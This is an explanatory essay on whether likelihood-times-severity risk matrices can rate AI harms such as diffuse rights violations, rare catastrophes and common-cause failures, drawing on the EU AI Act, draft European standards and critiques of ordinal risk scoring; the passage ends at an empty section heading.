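# Can likelihood-times-severity risk matrices handle rights violations and rare catastrophes?

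## What a risk matrix is and where the rules ask for one

A risk matrix is a grid for rating a danger by how likely it is and how bad it would be. One axis lists categories of likelihood, the other lists categories of severity, and each cell holds a rating such as low, medium or high, often shown as a colour. The US Department of Defense defined an early version for military systems in 1984. Safety staff in aviation, pharmaceuticals, offshore oil and cybersecurity now use these grids too, partly because a group can fill one in at a meeting without much statistics.

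Artificial intelligence is a newer use for risk matrices. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems, requires companies that put high-risk systems on the market to estimate the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them to an acceptable level. A matrix is an obvious tool for this, but it was developed for accidents to equipment and crews. AI brings other kinds of harm: wrongful decisions spread thinly over a large population, catastrophes without precedent, and single flaws that disable many organisations at once. Safety engineers, human rights specialists and decision theorists disagree about whether ratings of likelihood and severity can handle these harms.

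### Filling in a grid

An assessor starts from a hazard, a potential source of harm. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the military standard MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an unplanned event resulting in death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. A loose cable is a hazard. AI law needs a wider sense of the word, which also covers a hiring model whose training data contain hardly any successful applicants with a disability.

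The harm that may follow has a severity, which is how bad it would be, and a probability, such as 0.5% a year. The assessor sorts the probability into a band, called the "likelihood", and the grid shows only the band. In the five-by-five grid below, the bands are invented, and each cell's score is the likelihood number times the severity number. Scores up to 6 are green, 8 to 12 are amber, and 15 or more are red.

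| Likelihood (probability per year) | Severity 1: negligible | 2: minor | 3: serious | 4: one death | 5: mass death, or collapse of a service nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (above 10%) | 5 green | 10 amber | 15 red | 20 red | 25 red |
| 4 (1 to 10%) | 4 green | 8 amber | 12 amber | 16 red | 20 red |
| 3 (0.1 to 1%) | 3 green | 6 green | 9 amber | 12 amber | 15 red |
| 2 (0.01 to 0.1%) | 2 green | 4 green | 6 green | 8 amber | 10 amber |
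| 1 (below 0.01%) | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 green |

Suppose a hospital buys tablet computers whose batteries can overheat and burn a nurse badly enough to need surgery. According to the supplier's records, the probability of such a burn is 1 in 200 a year, or 0.5%, which scores 3 for likelihood. The burn is serious, which scores 3 for severity. Multiplying the two scores gives 9, so the hazard is rated amber.

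The hospital then applies its acceptance criterion, the rule for which risks it may accept. The hospital might accept green risks, require a director's signature for amber ones and forbid red ones. Suppose the director refuses to sign, and engineers fit a cut-off that stops a hot battery from charging. The probability falls to 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%, which is likelihood 2. The new score of 6 describes the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguard in place. Because this score is green, the hospital puts the tablets on the wards.

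Someone has to choose that criterion, because the grid doesn't determine it. Whoever set the edge of green at 6 could have chosen 4. The Department of Defense acknowledges this in its standard, which defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without additional mitigation.

### Three meanings of "risk"

Critics and defenders of risk matrices often misunderstand each other because they use the same word for a definition, a calculation and a rating read from a chart.

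Risk is defined as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. An assessor must consider both, but the definition doesn't specify how to combine them. For the battery, it gives only a probability of 0.5% a year and a severity of "serious burn".

The calculation is expected harm. The assessor multiplies the probability of each outcome by its harm and adds up the results:

Expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

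Here P(E) is the probability of an outcome E, s(E) is its severity expressed as a number, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Severity must therefore be measured in units that can be multiplied by a probability, such as deaths or euros. If a burn costs €100,000 in treatment and compensation, the battery's expected harm is €500 a year before the cut-off and €50 a year after it.

The chart reading uses ordinal scales, which put levels in order but don't give the distances between them. Severity 4 is worse than severity 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. The cut-off removed nine tenths of the battery's expected harm but lowered its score by only a third, from 9 to 6. A matrix score and an expected harm are both products, but multiplying ranks is a different operation with its own mathematical faults.

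The EU AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, which does not necessarily mean multiplying the two. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) find several readings of the word. It could mean expected harm, a balancing exercise that also counts a system's benefits and the costs of regulating it, or a severity-first rule, under which a regulator sorts systems by severity before considering probability. Which systems are classed as high-risk depends on the reading.

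Anyone who objects to "risk-based" assessment therefore needs to say whether they object to the grid, the expected-harm calculation or the legal definition of risk. Proofs that grids rank hazards wrongly usually treat expected harm as the correct ranking, so they count against the grid and, if anything, support the calculation. Human rights lawyers who complain that a low probability should not cancel out a grave violation have a case against expected harm and multiplied scores. Their complaint doesn't undermine the definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, because a rule that puts severity first still combines the two. A company can't justify its risk matrix by citing the legal definition, which requires only that it take account of probability and severity in some way.

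### What the standards and the law require

Among the finished texts that risk managers commonly cite, only MIL-STD-882E makes a grid compulsory, and none makes expected harm compulsory.

The military standard uses the usual definition of risk as a combination of severity and probability. It has four severity categories, from negligible to catastrophic, and five probability levels, from improbable to frequent, plus a sixth for hazards that engineers have eliminated. Excluding eliminated hazards, there are twenty combinations, each with a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. Programmes must use this matrix unless they obtain formal approval for a tailored one, which must itself derive from the standard's tables. The matrix assigns each level directly, without multiplication, and rates both catastrophic and marginal mishaps as "medium" when they are improbable.

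Two features of that table matter for AI. The highest category, catastrophic, starts at a single death or a loss of $10 million, so an accident that kills one sailor falls in the same category as one that destroys a city. Under the standard, real frequency data are preferable where they exist, and "improbable" generally means less than one in a million, but where data are missing, relying on verbal descriptions is "necessary and appropriate". The practical case for matrices is that people have to make decisions before statistics are available. These details come from the 2012 text; AcqNotes, a reference site on defence acquisition, dates the current issue to September 2023.

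The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance for its safety staff, describes the matrix as a broad-brush technique and warns against using it as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues. The matrix should be used to flag such issues for closer study. The guidance also notes that it is hard to know which combination of likelihood and consequence to enter, because an event such as a fire can end in no harm or in many deaths.

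The international standards require less. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of them. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing an organisation's risks, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Under that definition, a model's wrongful rejection of a job applicant counts as a risk only if fair treatment of applicants is among the objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, uses the bare definition of risk, based on the probability and severity of harm to people. A third document, IEC 31010, gives guidance on selecting assessment techniques, so a matrix is optional under it.

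The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, also defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. It does not prescribe a grid or a level of tolerable risk.

The AI Act's wording is closest to Guide 51. Article 3(2) defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence ..." with the severity of that harm. Article 9 then sets the working duties, which fall on the provider, the body that develops a system and puts it on the market, rather than on the deployer, the body that uses it. As the European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text in its version of 27 July 2026, the provider of a high-risk system must:

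- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in intended use;
- estimate and evaluate the risks in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate further risks that show up in data gathered after the system goes on sale;
- adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

Article 9 requires that, after those measures, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't mention a matrix or define acceptable risk numerically. It requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" but doesn't give values for those thresholds. A matrix rates hazards one at a time, so even a flawless one gives no rule for judging the system's overall risk. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development,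 design or technical information.

Gasiola and colleagues looked for an official method in Commission documents, from the original impact assessment to the 2025 guidelines, and found none. They worry about what they call "risk hacking", meaning that a provider free to choose its own method can pick one that produces a convenient rating. The worry is fair, since the bands in a grid are chosen just as the criterion is.

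### The draft European standard and the new dates

European law usually leaves such detail to standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat its product as meeting the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. The one on risk management, prEN 18228, is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), issued in May.

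The draft follows established product-safety practice and names the same two key components of risk, the probability of harm and its severity. Unlike ISO 31000, it covers only risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not risks to the organisation itself. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes both a person's death and a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a single process has to cover both.

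The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it doesn't specify an acceptable level. Two providers of near-identical hiring tools could therefore both follow the standard, apply different criteria and reach opposite conclusions. Leaving the level open is defensible, because a single number could hardly suit every product from a recruitment tool to a surgical robot. ISO 14971, the medical device standard from which the draft takes some of its vocabulary, also leaves it open. But makers of medical devices can base their criteria on a long record of injuries and cures, and nobody has a comparable record of unlawful rejections by hiring models.

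In early December 2026 the document is still a draft. It went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, on 7 May. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date and lists the text as not harmonised, so it carries no presumption of conformity yet. In Germany, the public could comment on a bilingual version from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

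Those comments may not change the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If an enquiry ends positively and the two bodies skip the formal vote, they hold the comments over for the next version. A sound objection to how the draft handles rights could therefore have to wait. Criticism of the process has also come from inside the EU. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about how the standards are developed.

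The high-risk rules, including Article 9, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them and gives late standards as one reason. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028. If prEN 18228 is published when forecast, providers of Annex III systems will then have about eight months until their deadline.

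### Four hazards for comparison

Four hazards, taken together, put the most strain on the method. All their figures are invented, for easy arithmetic rather than realism.

| Hazard | What goes wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| A: hiring tool | The tool wrongly rejects applicants on grounds such as disability | 0.2% of 2 million applicants a year |
| B: general-purpose model | The model helps someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people | 1 in 20,000 a year |
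| C: triage model | A model that 1,000 hospitals use to decide which patients to treat first fails seriously | 0.5% a year at any one hospital |
| D: warehouse robot | The robot kills one worker | 1 in 2 a year |

Hazard D is the control case. It is the kind of accident engineers devised the matrix for, with one machine, one victim, and an event nobody could overlook.

Hazard A is a diffuse harm: small or improbable for each person, but large across a whole population. The tool wrongs 4,000 people a year, most of whom will never learn why they received no interview. Hazard A also violates a right, and it is unclear whether a severity scale made for injuries can rate such a violation at all. There is a literature on this question in human rights impact assessment.

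Both of hazard B's numbers are a problem. The event has never happened, so no record supports the figure of 1 in 20,000, and the harm is so large that a small error in the probability changes the expected number of deaths by many. Hazard C looks unremarkable to any single hospital, but all 1,000 hospitals run the same model. A flaw in it could produce a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a defect. The 0.5% figure alone doesn't show whether failures would happen one at a time or all on the same day.

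The four would fall under different rules. Annex III covers recruitment, so Article 9 will bind the provider of the hiring tool from December 2027. Either date could apply to the triage model, depending on whether it counts as a medical device. For the warehouse robot, the European Parliament and Council have moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Hazard B arises from a general-purpose model, and the Act regulates such models under separate provisions, based on their capabilities.

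## Building the grid: what happens when two rankings are multiplied

Hazards B and D are the easiest of the four to score because both end in deaths. Hazard B, the general-purpose model that helps someone carry out an attack, has a probability of 1 in 20,000 (0.005%) a year, which puts it at likelihood 1. Its severity is 5, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5 and is rated green. Hazard D, the warehouse robot, has a 50% probability of killing a worker each year. Its likelihood is 5 and its severity is 4, so it scores 5 × 4 = 20, well within the red range.

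Expected harm ranks them in the opposite order. An attack that kills 100,000 people with a probability of 1 in 20,000 a year causes 5 deaths a year on average, and the robot causes 0.5. Yet under the hospital's acceptance criterion, a manager could accept hazard B without asking anyone but would have to forbid hazard D. Nobody could know a figure like 1 in 20,000 with much confidence, and decision theorists dispute whether expected deaths are the right measure for catastrophes. Still, people mostly use a matrix as a quick substitute for this calculation, and here it reverses the order.

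### Why the product has no fixed meaning

Part of the problem is the multiplication itself. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) starts from S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. Weights and distances are on a ratio scale, so they can be meaningfully multiplied and divided. The categories of a matrix, like school grades, are only ordinal, so they can be ranked but not meaningfully multiplied.

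Anyone may renumber an ordinal scale as long as the order stays the same. Krisper lists scales that run from 1 to 5, from 0 to 4, from 5 down to 1, and from 1 to 16 by doubling. If an assessor numbers both axes from 0, hazard B scores 0 × 4 = 0, as if it posed no risk. If the assessor keeps the original numbers but relabels severity 5 as 50, because mass death is so much worse than one death, B scores 50 against D's 20. All these versions list the categories in the same order, so none is more correct than the others, yet they rank the hazards differently. By contrast, converting euros into cents multiplies every expected loss by 100, so their order stays the same.

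Dropping the multiplication doesn't prevent reversed rankings. The US military standard doesn't multiply, yet the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found a reversal in an earlier edition, MIL-STD-882C. In Krisper's retelling, one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, while another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category, which has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week count the same as one. The bigger spill therefore gets the higher rating, "high" against "medium", even though the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

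### Cox's conditions for a consistent grid

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox worked out how far any grid can agree with expected harm. A 2009 post on the blog Eight to Late, *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains his conditions and sketches why they lead to his main theorem.

If we measure probability and severity on scales from 0 to 1 and treat their product as the true size of the risk, hazards of equal risk lie along a curve, because severity has to fall as probability rises for the product to stay constant. The grid's cells have horizontal and vertical edges, which can't follow these curves, so some mismatch is unavoidable. Cox therefore asks mainly that the grid get its extremes right, and sets three conditions.

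Weak consistency means that every hazard in a red cell has a higher product than every hazard in a green one. A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green cell, because a curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would slope down across both cells, leaving some green points above it and some red points below. The lowest likelihood row and the lowest severity column can't contain any red either, because their cells include points whose product is close to zero. A weakly consistent grid therefore needs at least three colours.

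Betweenness means that if a hazard's probability and severity both rise gradually, its colour passes through an intermediate one between green and red. A two-by-two grid can't meet this condition. Consistent colouring means that equal risks get equal colours. Cox requires this only for red and green because no grid can achieve it throughout.

The conditions force the lowest row and the lowest column to be green, and keep red out of the second-lowest row and column. A three-by-three grid in three colours has only one possible pattern, with a single red cell in the corner where likelihood and severity are both highest. A four-by-four grid also has only one possible pattern, with four red cells. According to Krisper, a five-by-five grid has two.

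Cox's conditions are awkward for rare catastrophes because they turn the whole lowest likelihood row green, including hazard B's cell. The five-by-five example grid already has green along both edges, no red in the next row or column, and amber wherever green would otherwise meet red. It still rates B below D, because this colour pattern is necessary for consistency but doesn't guarantee it. B's green cell includes hazards with 10 or more expected deaths a year, while D's red cell includes hazards with as few as 0.1 expected deaths a year.

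Equal-sized categories, which the theorem assumes, don't help either. Suppose severity from 0 to 100,000 deaths and probability from 0 to 100% were each divided into five equal categories. One death and 19,000 deaths would then share the lowest severity category, and B and D would both be green. The grid would no longer rank them in the wrong order, but it would give them the same rating.

### Ties, wide categories and ratings worse than chance

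Cox found that a typical matrix can compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards correctly and unambiguously, often less than 10%. One reason is that many pairs get the same colour. The example grid has 12 green cells, 7 amber and 6 red, so if hazards were spread evenly over the cells, 37% of pairs would share a colour. Many other pairs differ in colour but come from cells whose ranges of expected harm overlap, so the colours don't show which hazard is worse. Real hazards aren't randomly chosen, and a matrix would correctly compare more than 10% of pairs in a register with a few obviously large risks and many trivial ones.

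Cox uses the term "range compression" for what happens when a matrix gives very different risks the same rating. It is worst in open-ended categories, and hazard B is in two of them, likelihood 1 and severity 5. An attack a thousand times less probable, or one that killed ten million people, would still score 5, the same as B.

The most serious problem is that ratings can be worse than random when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that severe hazards are rare and mild ones frequent. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe how Cox showed this with a two-by-two grid. Hazards low on both axes are rated low, those high on both are rated high, and the rest are rated medium. In Cox's example, each hazard's frequency equals a constant minus its severity.

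Suppose each hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, and the matrix divides each axis at 0.5. A hazard in the low cell has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its product is at least 0.125. A hazard in a medium cell has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its product is less than 0.125. Whenever two hazards have different ratings, the one with the higher rating is therefore the smaller risk. Using the ratings to pick the larger risk is less accurate than picking at random, which would be right half the time.

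Real hazards don't lie on such a tidy line, but we should expect a negative correlation in a risk register. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk managers have spent decades making the most harmful events rarer. Selection adds to the effect, because people rarely record hazards that are both rare and trivial, and a machine that often caused catastrophes wouldn't stay in use. The remaining hazards are mostly frequent small harms and rare large ones, like D and B.

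### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel checked how petroleum engineers use matrices. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine JPT, describes their search. They found 527 papers in the industry's database and discarded those from before 2000. Of the 407 that remained, 68 both recommended matrices and demonstrated one. Removing repeated examples left 30.

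Most of the papers they examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Matrices can also give very different losses the same score, a fault called range compression. If "catastrophic" starts at $20 million, a loss just above that gets the same score as one of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout. The three researchers found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and they identified three faults that earlier critics had missed.

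The ranking can depend on whether the scores ascend or descend. Five of the 30 papers used descending scores, where 1 is the worst category. On the usual ascending scale, the hospital's tablet battery, with its cut-off fitted, scores 2 × 3 = 6 and hazard B scores 1 × 5 = 5, so a possible burn outranks an attack that kills 100,000 people. On a descending scale with the same categories, the battery scores 4 × 3 = 12 and B scores 5 × 1 = 5. Lower scores are now worse, so B outranks the battery.

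The ranking is also unstable. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that a small change in the category ranges could greatly change the order of priorities. Lowering the bottom edge of likelihood 2 from 0.01% to 0.004% would double hazard B's score to 10 and turn it amber, even if nothing about the model changed.

The last of the three is distortion, which they measured with a "lie factor", a ratio borrowed from criticism of misleading charts. It compares the size of a difference as drawn with its size in the data. None of the 30 papers gave enough figures to calculate one, so a reader couldn't check their ratings against expected losses.

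### How people read a matrix

This mathematics assumes that readers understand the scales. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in two randomised online experiments with the British public. In the first, 1,426 people saw invented flood risks in one of four formats: a standard grid, a grid of square cells, a grid whose cells grew towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph. The likelihood categories rose in roughly fivefold steps, as in the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies.

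Participants answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two flood-protection measures had reduced likelihood more. Those with the standard grid averaged 7.60 correct answers and those with plain text averaged 7.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with the growing cells averaged 7.75, a small but statistically significant gain over text.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also changed the numbers on the axes. Some participants saw categories labelled 1 to 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which show the fivefold steps. The average rose from 7.61 to 10.39. The gain was still large after the researchers removed questions that people could answer just by reading the new labels.

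*Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a research poster by Sutherland and Protopopescu, reports that the UK government used the growing-cell shape in its 2020 National Risk Register. It also reports that scores rose from 7 correct answers out of 18 with an ordinary grid to 11 with the redesign. Nearly all of the improvement came from the new labels and explanations printed on the axes, not from the shape. With those in place, the score was 10.86 for ordinary cells and 11.05 for growing cells.

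Most participants had never worked with a matrix, and they compared only one or two risks at a time, so their scores may not apply to a safety engineer working with a full risk register. But experience may not protect people from the effect of colour. Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people prefer measures that move a risk from one colour to another, and that this bias is strongest in highly numerate people. They advise leaving colour out when the purpose is to inform. Their colour study was still under review when they made the poster.

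### How far the repairs go

Better labels make a grid easier to read but don't move any hazard to a different cell. With labels from 1 to 625 on both axes, hazard B scores 1 × 625 = 625 and hazard D scores 625 × 125 = 78,125.

A more fundamental change is to use logarithmic scales, on which each category is a fixed multiple of the one below it. The likelihood axis of the example grid already works this way, in tenfold steps, but the severity axis jumps from one death to mass death. An assessor could extend the severity axis in tenfold steps, so that one death is 4, ten deaths are 5, and 100,000 deaths are 9. The bottom likelihood category would also need a lower edge, at 0.001%, with further categories beneath it. To keep the numbering comparable, the assessor would leave B at likelihood 1 and number the extra categories 0, −1 and so on.

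If each step on a scale means "ten times as much", the assessor must add the ranks instead of multiplying them. Each rank is then a rounded logarithm, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the numbers behind them. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, adds ranks for severity, exposure and controllability. Krisper objects that addition is as undefined on an ordinal scale as multiplication, which is right for arbitrary ranks but not for logarithmic ones.

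| Version of the grid | Hazard B | Hazard D | Rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ranks multiplied | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5 × 4 = 20 | D |
| Original, ranks added | 1 + 5 = 6 | 5 + 4 = 9 | D |
| Severity extended, ranks multiplied | 1 × 9 = 9 | 5 × 4 = 20 | D |
| Severity extended, ranks added | 1 + 9 = 10 | 5 + 4 = 9 | B |

The order is right only with both changes, and the one-point gap then matches the tenfold difference in expected deaths. Because the scores are rounded, two hazards with the same total can still differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm, and a hazard can outrank one that is nearly ten times as bad.

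Vatanpour and colleagues tested logarithmic categories on real data for twelve infections that Canadian patients might catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency were negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox warned about. Yet every infection rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection rated low, and the researchers had to add invented data points to produce a reversal. The matrix did show range compression, with the low category covering a thousandfold spread in risk. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

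This is the best evidence for the defence, but it isn't strong. The researchers assigned the severity figures themselves, one round number per category, and they acknowledge that the correct ordering was to be expected given how they built the grid. Their top severity category also starts at a single death, so it would group one fatal infection with an epidemic. The exercise therefore doesn't test a hazard like B.

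A more modest defence, in line with the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, is that a matrix should only screen hazards for closer study. This solves the problem of ties, because nobody has to rank the hazards within a colour. But if colour decides which hazards are studied, the screen misses B, which is green. The screen works only with an extra rule that sends everything in the top severity column for study, whatever its likelihood, and that rule does not use the score.

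N. J. Duijm, whom Sutherland and colleagues cite among the theoretical critics of matrices, has recommended improvements to matrix design and proposed a diagram with continuous scales as an alternative. If both axes are logarithmic, hazards of equal expected harm lie on a straight diagonal line, and B appears clearly above the line through D. Reversals and range compression both disappear. But the assessor now needs an actual probability and number of deaths for each hazard, and the matrix was attractive mainly because it didn't require them.

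### A developer's score from 1 to 64

Multiplied scores have reached AI companies' own safety policies. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also releases AI models, scores hazards from 1 to 64. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, the company's safety framework, give this formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency scores range from 1 to 4. The other terms score 0.5, 1 or 2 each, with the top score for harm that is permanent, instantaneous, random or caused by hidden faults. Duration and speed of onset together make up "severity", so no term covers how many people are hurt or how badly. One sudden death and 100,000 sudden deaths both get the maximum severity of 4. Hazard B has a frequency of 1, so it can't score more than 16 even with the top score on every other term. Hazard D, the robot, has a frequency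 of 4 and can't score less than 16, so B can tie with it but never outrank it.

The detectability term lowers a hazard's score when the hazard is easier to detect, even if the hazard itself is no smaller. Krisper criticises a similar factor in failure mode and effects analysis, an older engineering method, for the same reason. Detection does help if someone has time to intervene, but the formula lowers the score by the same amount whether or not they do. The framework's sample entry also contains a mistake. It gives a disinformation hazard an initial score of 49, but the highest score below 64 that the scoring table can produce is 48.

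NVIDIA staff also rate each model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy before the detailed assessment, and take the highest of the three ratings. A frontier model, defined as more capable than any existing model, gets a 5 and needs approval from an independent committee such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. Taking the highest rating is sounder than multiplying, because a low rating on one criterion can't offset a high rating on another.

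The framework has applied since August 2025, with no known withdrawal as of early December 2026. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, includes it among twelve published policies in its overview, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Parts of it are now dated, however. Simkin and colleagues state that NVIDIA has no frontier models under development, but in March NVIDIA (2026) announced a coalition with other AI developers to build open models at the frontier level. In October, Scovetta (2026) introduced a newer white paper from Microsoft and NVIDIA in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The white paper offers a taxonomy of risks, evaluations and controls for businesses that deploy models with downloadable weights, so it doesn't obviously replace a developer's own framework.

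Whatever the formula, a score is of little use without an acceptance criterion, and AI developers rarely state one clearly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' policies, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

### What the faults look like in a finished register

A risk register usually lists hazards with the highest score first. Here are hazards B and D on the original grid, with the tablet battery after its repair.

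| Hazard | Score | Colour | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: warehouse robot | 20 | red | 0.5 deaths a year |
| Tablet battery with cut-off | 6 | green | 0.0005 serious burns a year |
| B: general-purpose model | 5 | green | 5 deaths a year |

The hazard with the most expected deaths ranks last, and because it is green, nobody has to look at it again. The scores also misdirect spending. A safeguard that made hazard B ten times less probable would save 4.5 lives a year on average, but B would still score 5 because the grid has no lower likelihood category. The same tenfold reduction for the robot would save 0.45 lives a year and lower its score to 16. A second tenfold reduction would save only another 0.045 but turn the robot amber. A manager whose target is to have no red entries would therefore pay for both reductions before spending anything on B. Cox's warning that nobody can allocate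 safety budgets well from matrix categories applies to this register.

A board also can't add up the ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a list of limitations from the international standard on assessment techniques, one of which is that no particular number of low risks amounts to a medium one. Fifty green entries might be fifty batteries, or they might include several hazards like B. Another limitation on the list is that different raters tend to give different scores, so an entry may move from amber to green between two meetings only because the assessor changed.

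Readers can spot some of these faults without statistics. An entry in the top severity category or the bottom likelihood category is worth checking, because those categories have no outer limit. So is a safeguard that leaves the score unchanged or moves it just across a colour boundary. But no one can tell from the scores alone that B and D are in the wrong order, because the underlying probabilities and deaths can't be worked out from 5 and 20. If the register also records the assessor's original estimates, a reader can redo the calculation.

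## Choosing what counts as one event

A recorded estimate helps readers only if they know what was estimated. The hiring tool in hazard A wrongly rejects an estimated 0.2% of its 2 million applicants a year on grounds such as disability. An assessor can rate this hazard green, amber or red without misstating anything, depending on what counts as one event.

### One hiring tool, three colours

Suppose each person applies once, and the assessor rates a single wrongful rejection as a minor harm, severity 2. Human rights specialists would dispute that rating, but it keeps the example simple.

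| The event | Probability | Score | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool wrongs one given applicant | 0.2% | 3 × 2 = 6 | green |
| The tool wrongs someone this year | almost 100% | 5 × 2 = 10 | amber |
| The tool wrongs about 4,000 people this year | almost 100% | 5 × 4 = 20 | red |

The probability jumps between the first two rows because small probabilities accumulate. If each application independently has probability p of an error, the probability of at least one error in n applications is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.2%, this probability passes 10%, the threshold for likelihood 5, at 53 applications. Since 5 is the highest score, a firm with 53 applicants and a national system with 2 million get the same likelihood score.

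The amber row is also inconsistent, because it combines the probability that the tool wrongs at least one person with the harm to exactly one, which leaves out the other 3,999. The red row includes them, but the assessor then has to rate the severity of 4,000 wrongful rejections on a scale whose fourth category is "one death", and the grid includes no guidance on how to do that.

Expected harm avoids the problem because the total is the same whether the assessor adds it up by applicant, by employer or by month. If s is the harm of one wrongful rejection, the yearly total is 2,000,000 × 0.002 × s = 4,000s. On the grid, the number of applicants affects the rating only if the assessor includes it in the severity score.

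The likelihood column's heading, "probability per year", doesn't settle the matter either. The green row fits that heading, because someone who applies once a year has a 0.2% probability of wrongful rejection per year. But the score also depends on which population is counted as exposed. If all 4,000 victims are among 100,000 disabled applicants, those applicants have a 4% probability of wrongful rejection, which gives a likelihood of 4 and an amber score of 8. The 0.2% figure is lower because it also includes 1.9 million other applicants who were never at risk.

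The same trick works on machinery. Hazard D, the warehouse robot, scores 20 over a year. If the robot runs for 2,000 hours a year, the probability of a death in any one hour is roughly 0.03%, which lowers the score to 2 × 4 = 8 and turns the hazard from red to amber. A safety engineer would spot this immediately because the column heading specifies the period. With hazard A, an assessor can use the specified period and still change the colour by choosing what counts as one event.

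### Risk hacking

Gasiola and colleagues compare the problem to a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain might mean that it rains at some point on four such days in ten, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain before midnight is nearly certain. Similarly, an AI system can look safe if the event is "this interaction causes harm" and dangerous if it is "some interaction causes harm this year". Choosing the more convenient definition is one form of risk hacking.

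In their most troubling example, a provider equates probability with the frequency it has observed, so a harm it has never observed has zero probability and therefore zero risk. The provider then has a reason to collect as little data as possible.

This could easily happen with Hazard A. If the provider audits 100 applications, there is an 82% chance that it finds no wrongful rejections. It can then report a probability of 0% and a score of 1 × 2 = 2, which is green. But a tool that wrongly rejected 3% of applicants would also produce a clean audit about one time in twenty. From the same audit, a cautious assessor would therefore use 3%, roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and score the hazard 4 × 2 = 8, which is amber.

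Gasiola and colleagues attribute the zero to a "frequentist" view of probability, which is a little unfair, because a competent frequentist would report the interval. They also argue from incentives and don't document a case of a provider doing this. But even an honest provider could end up with the zero. Rejected applicants rarely learn the reason, so a company that waits for complaints will find few. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several definitions, since no single one suits every system.

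### Harms that no single event contains

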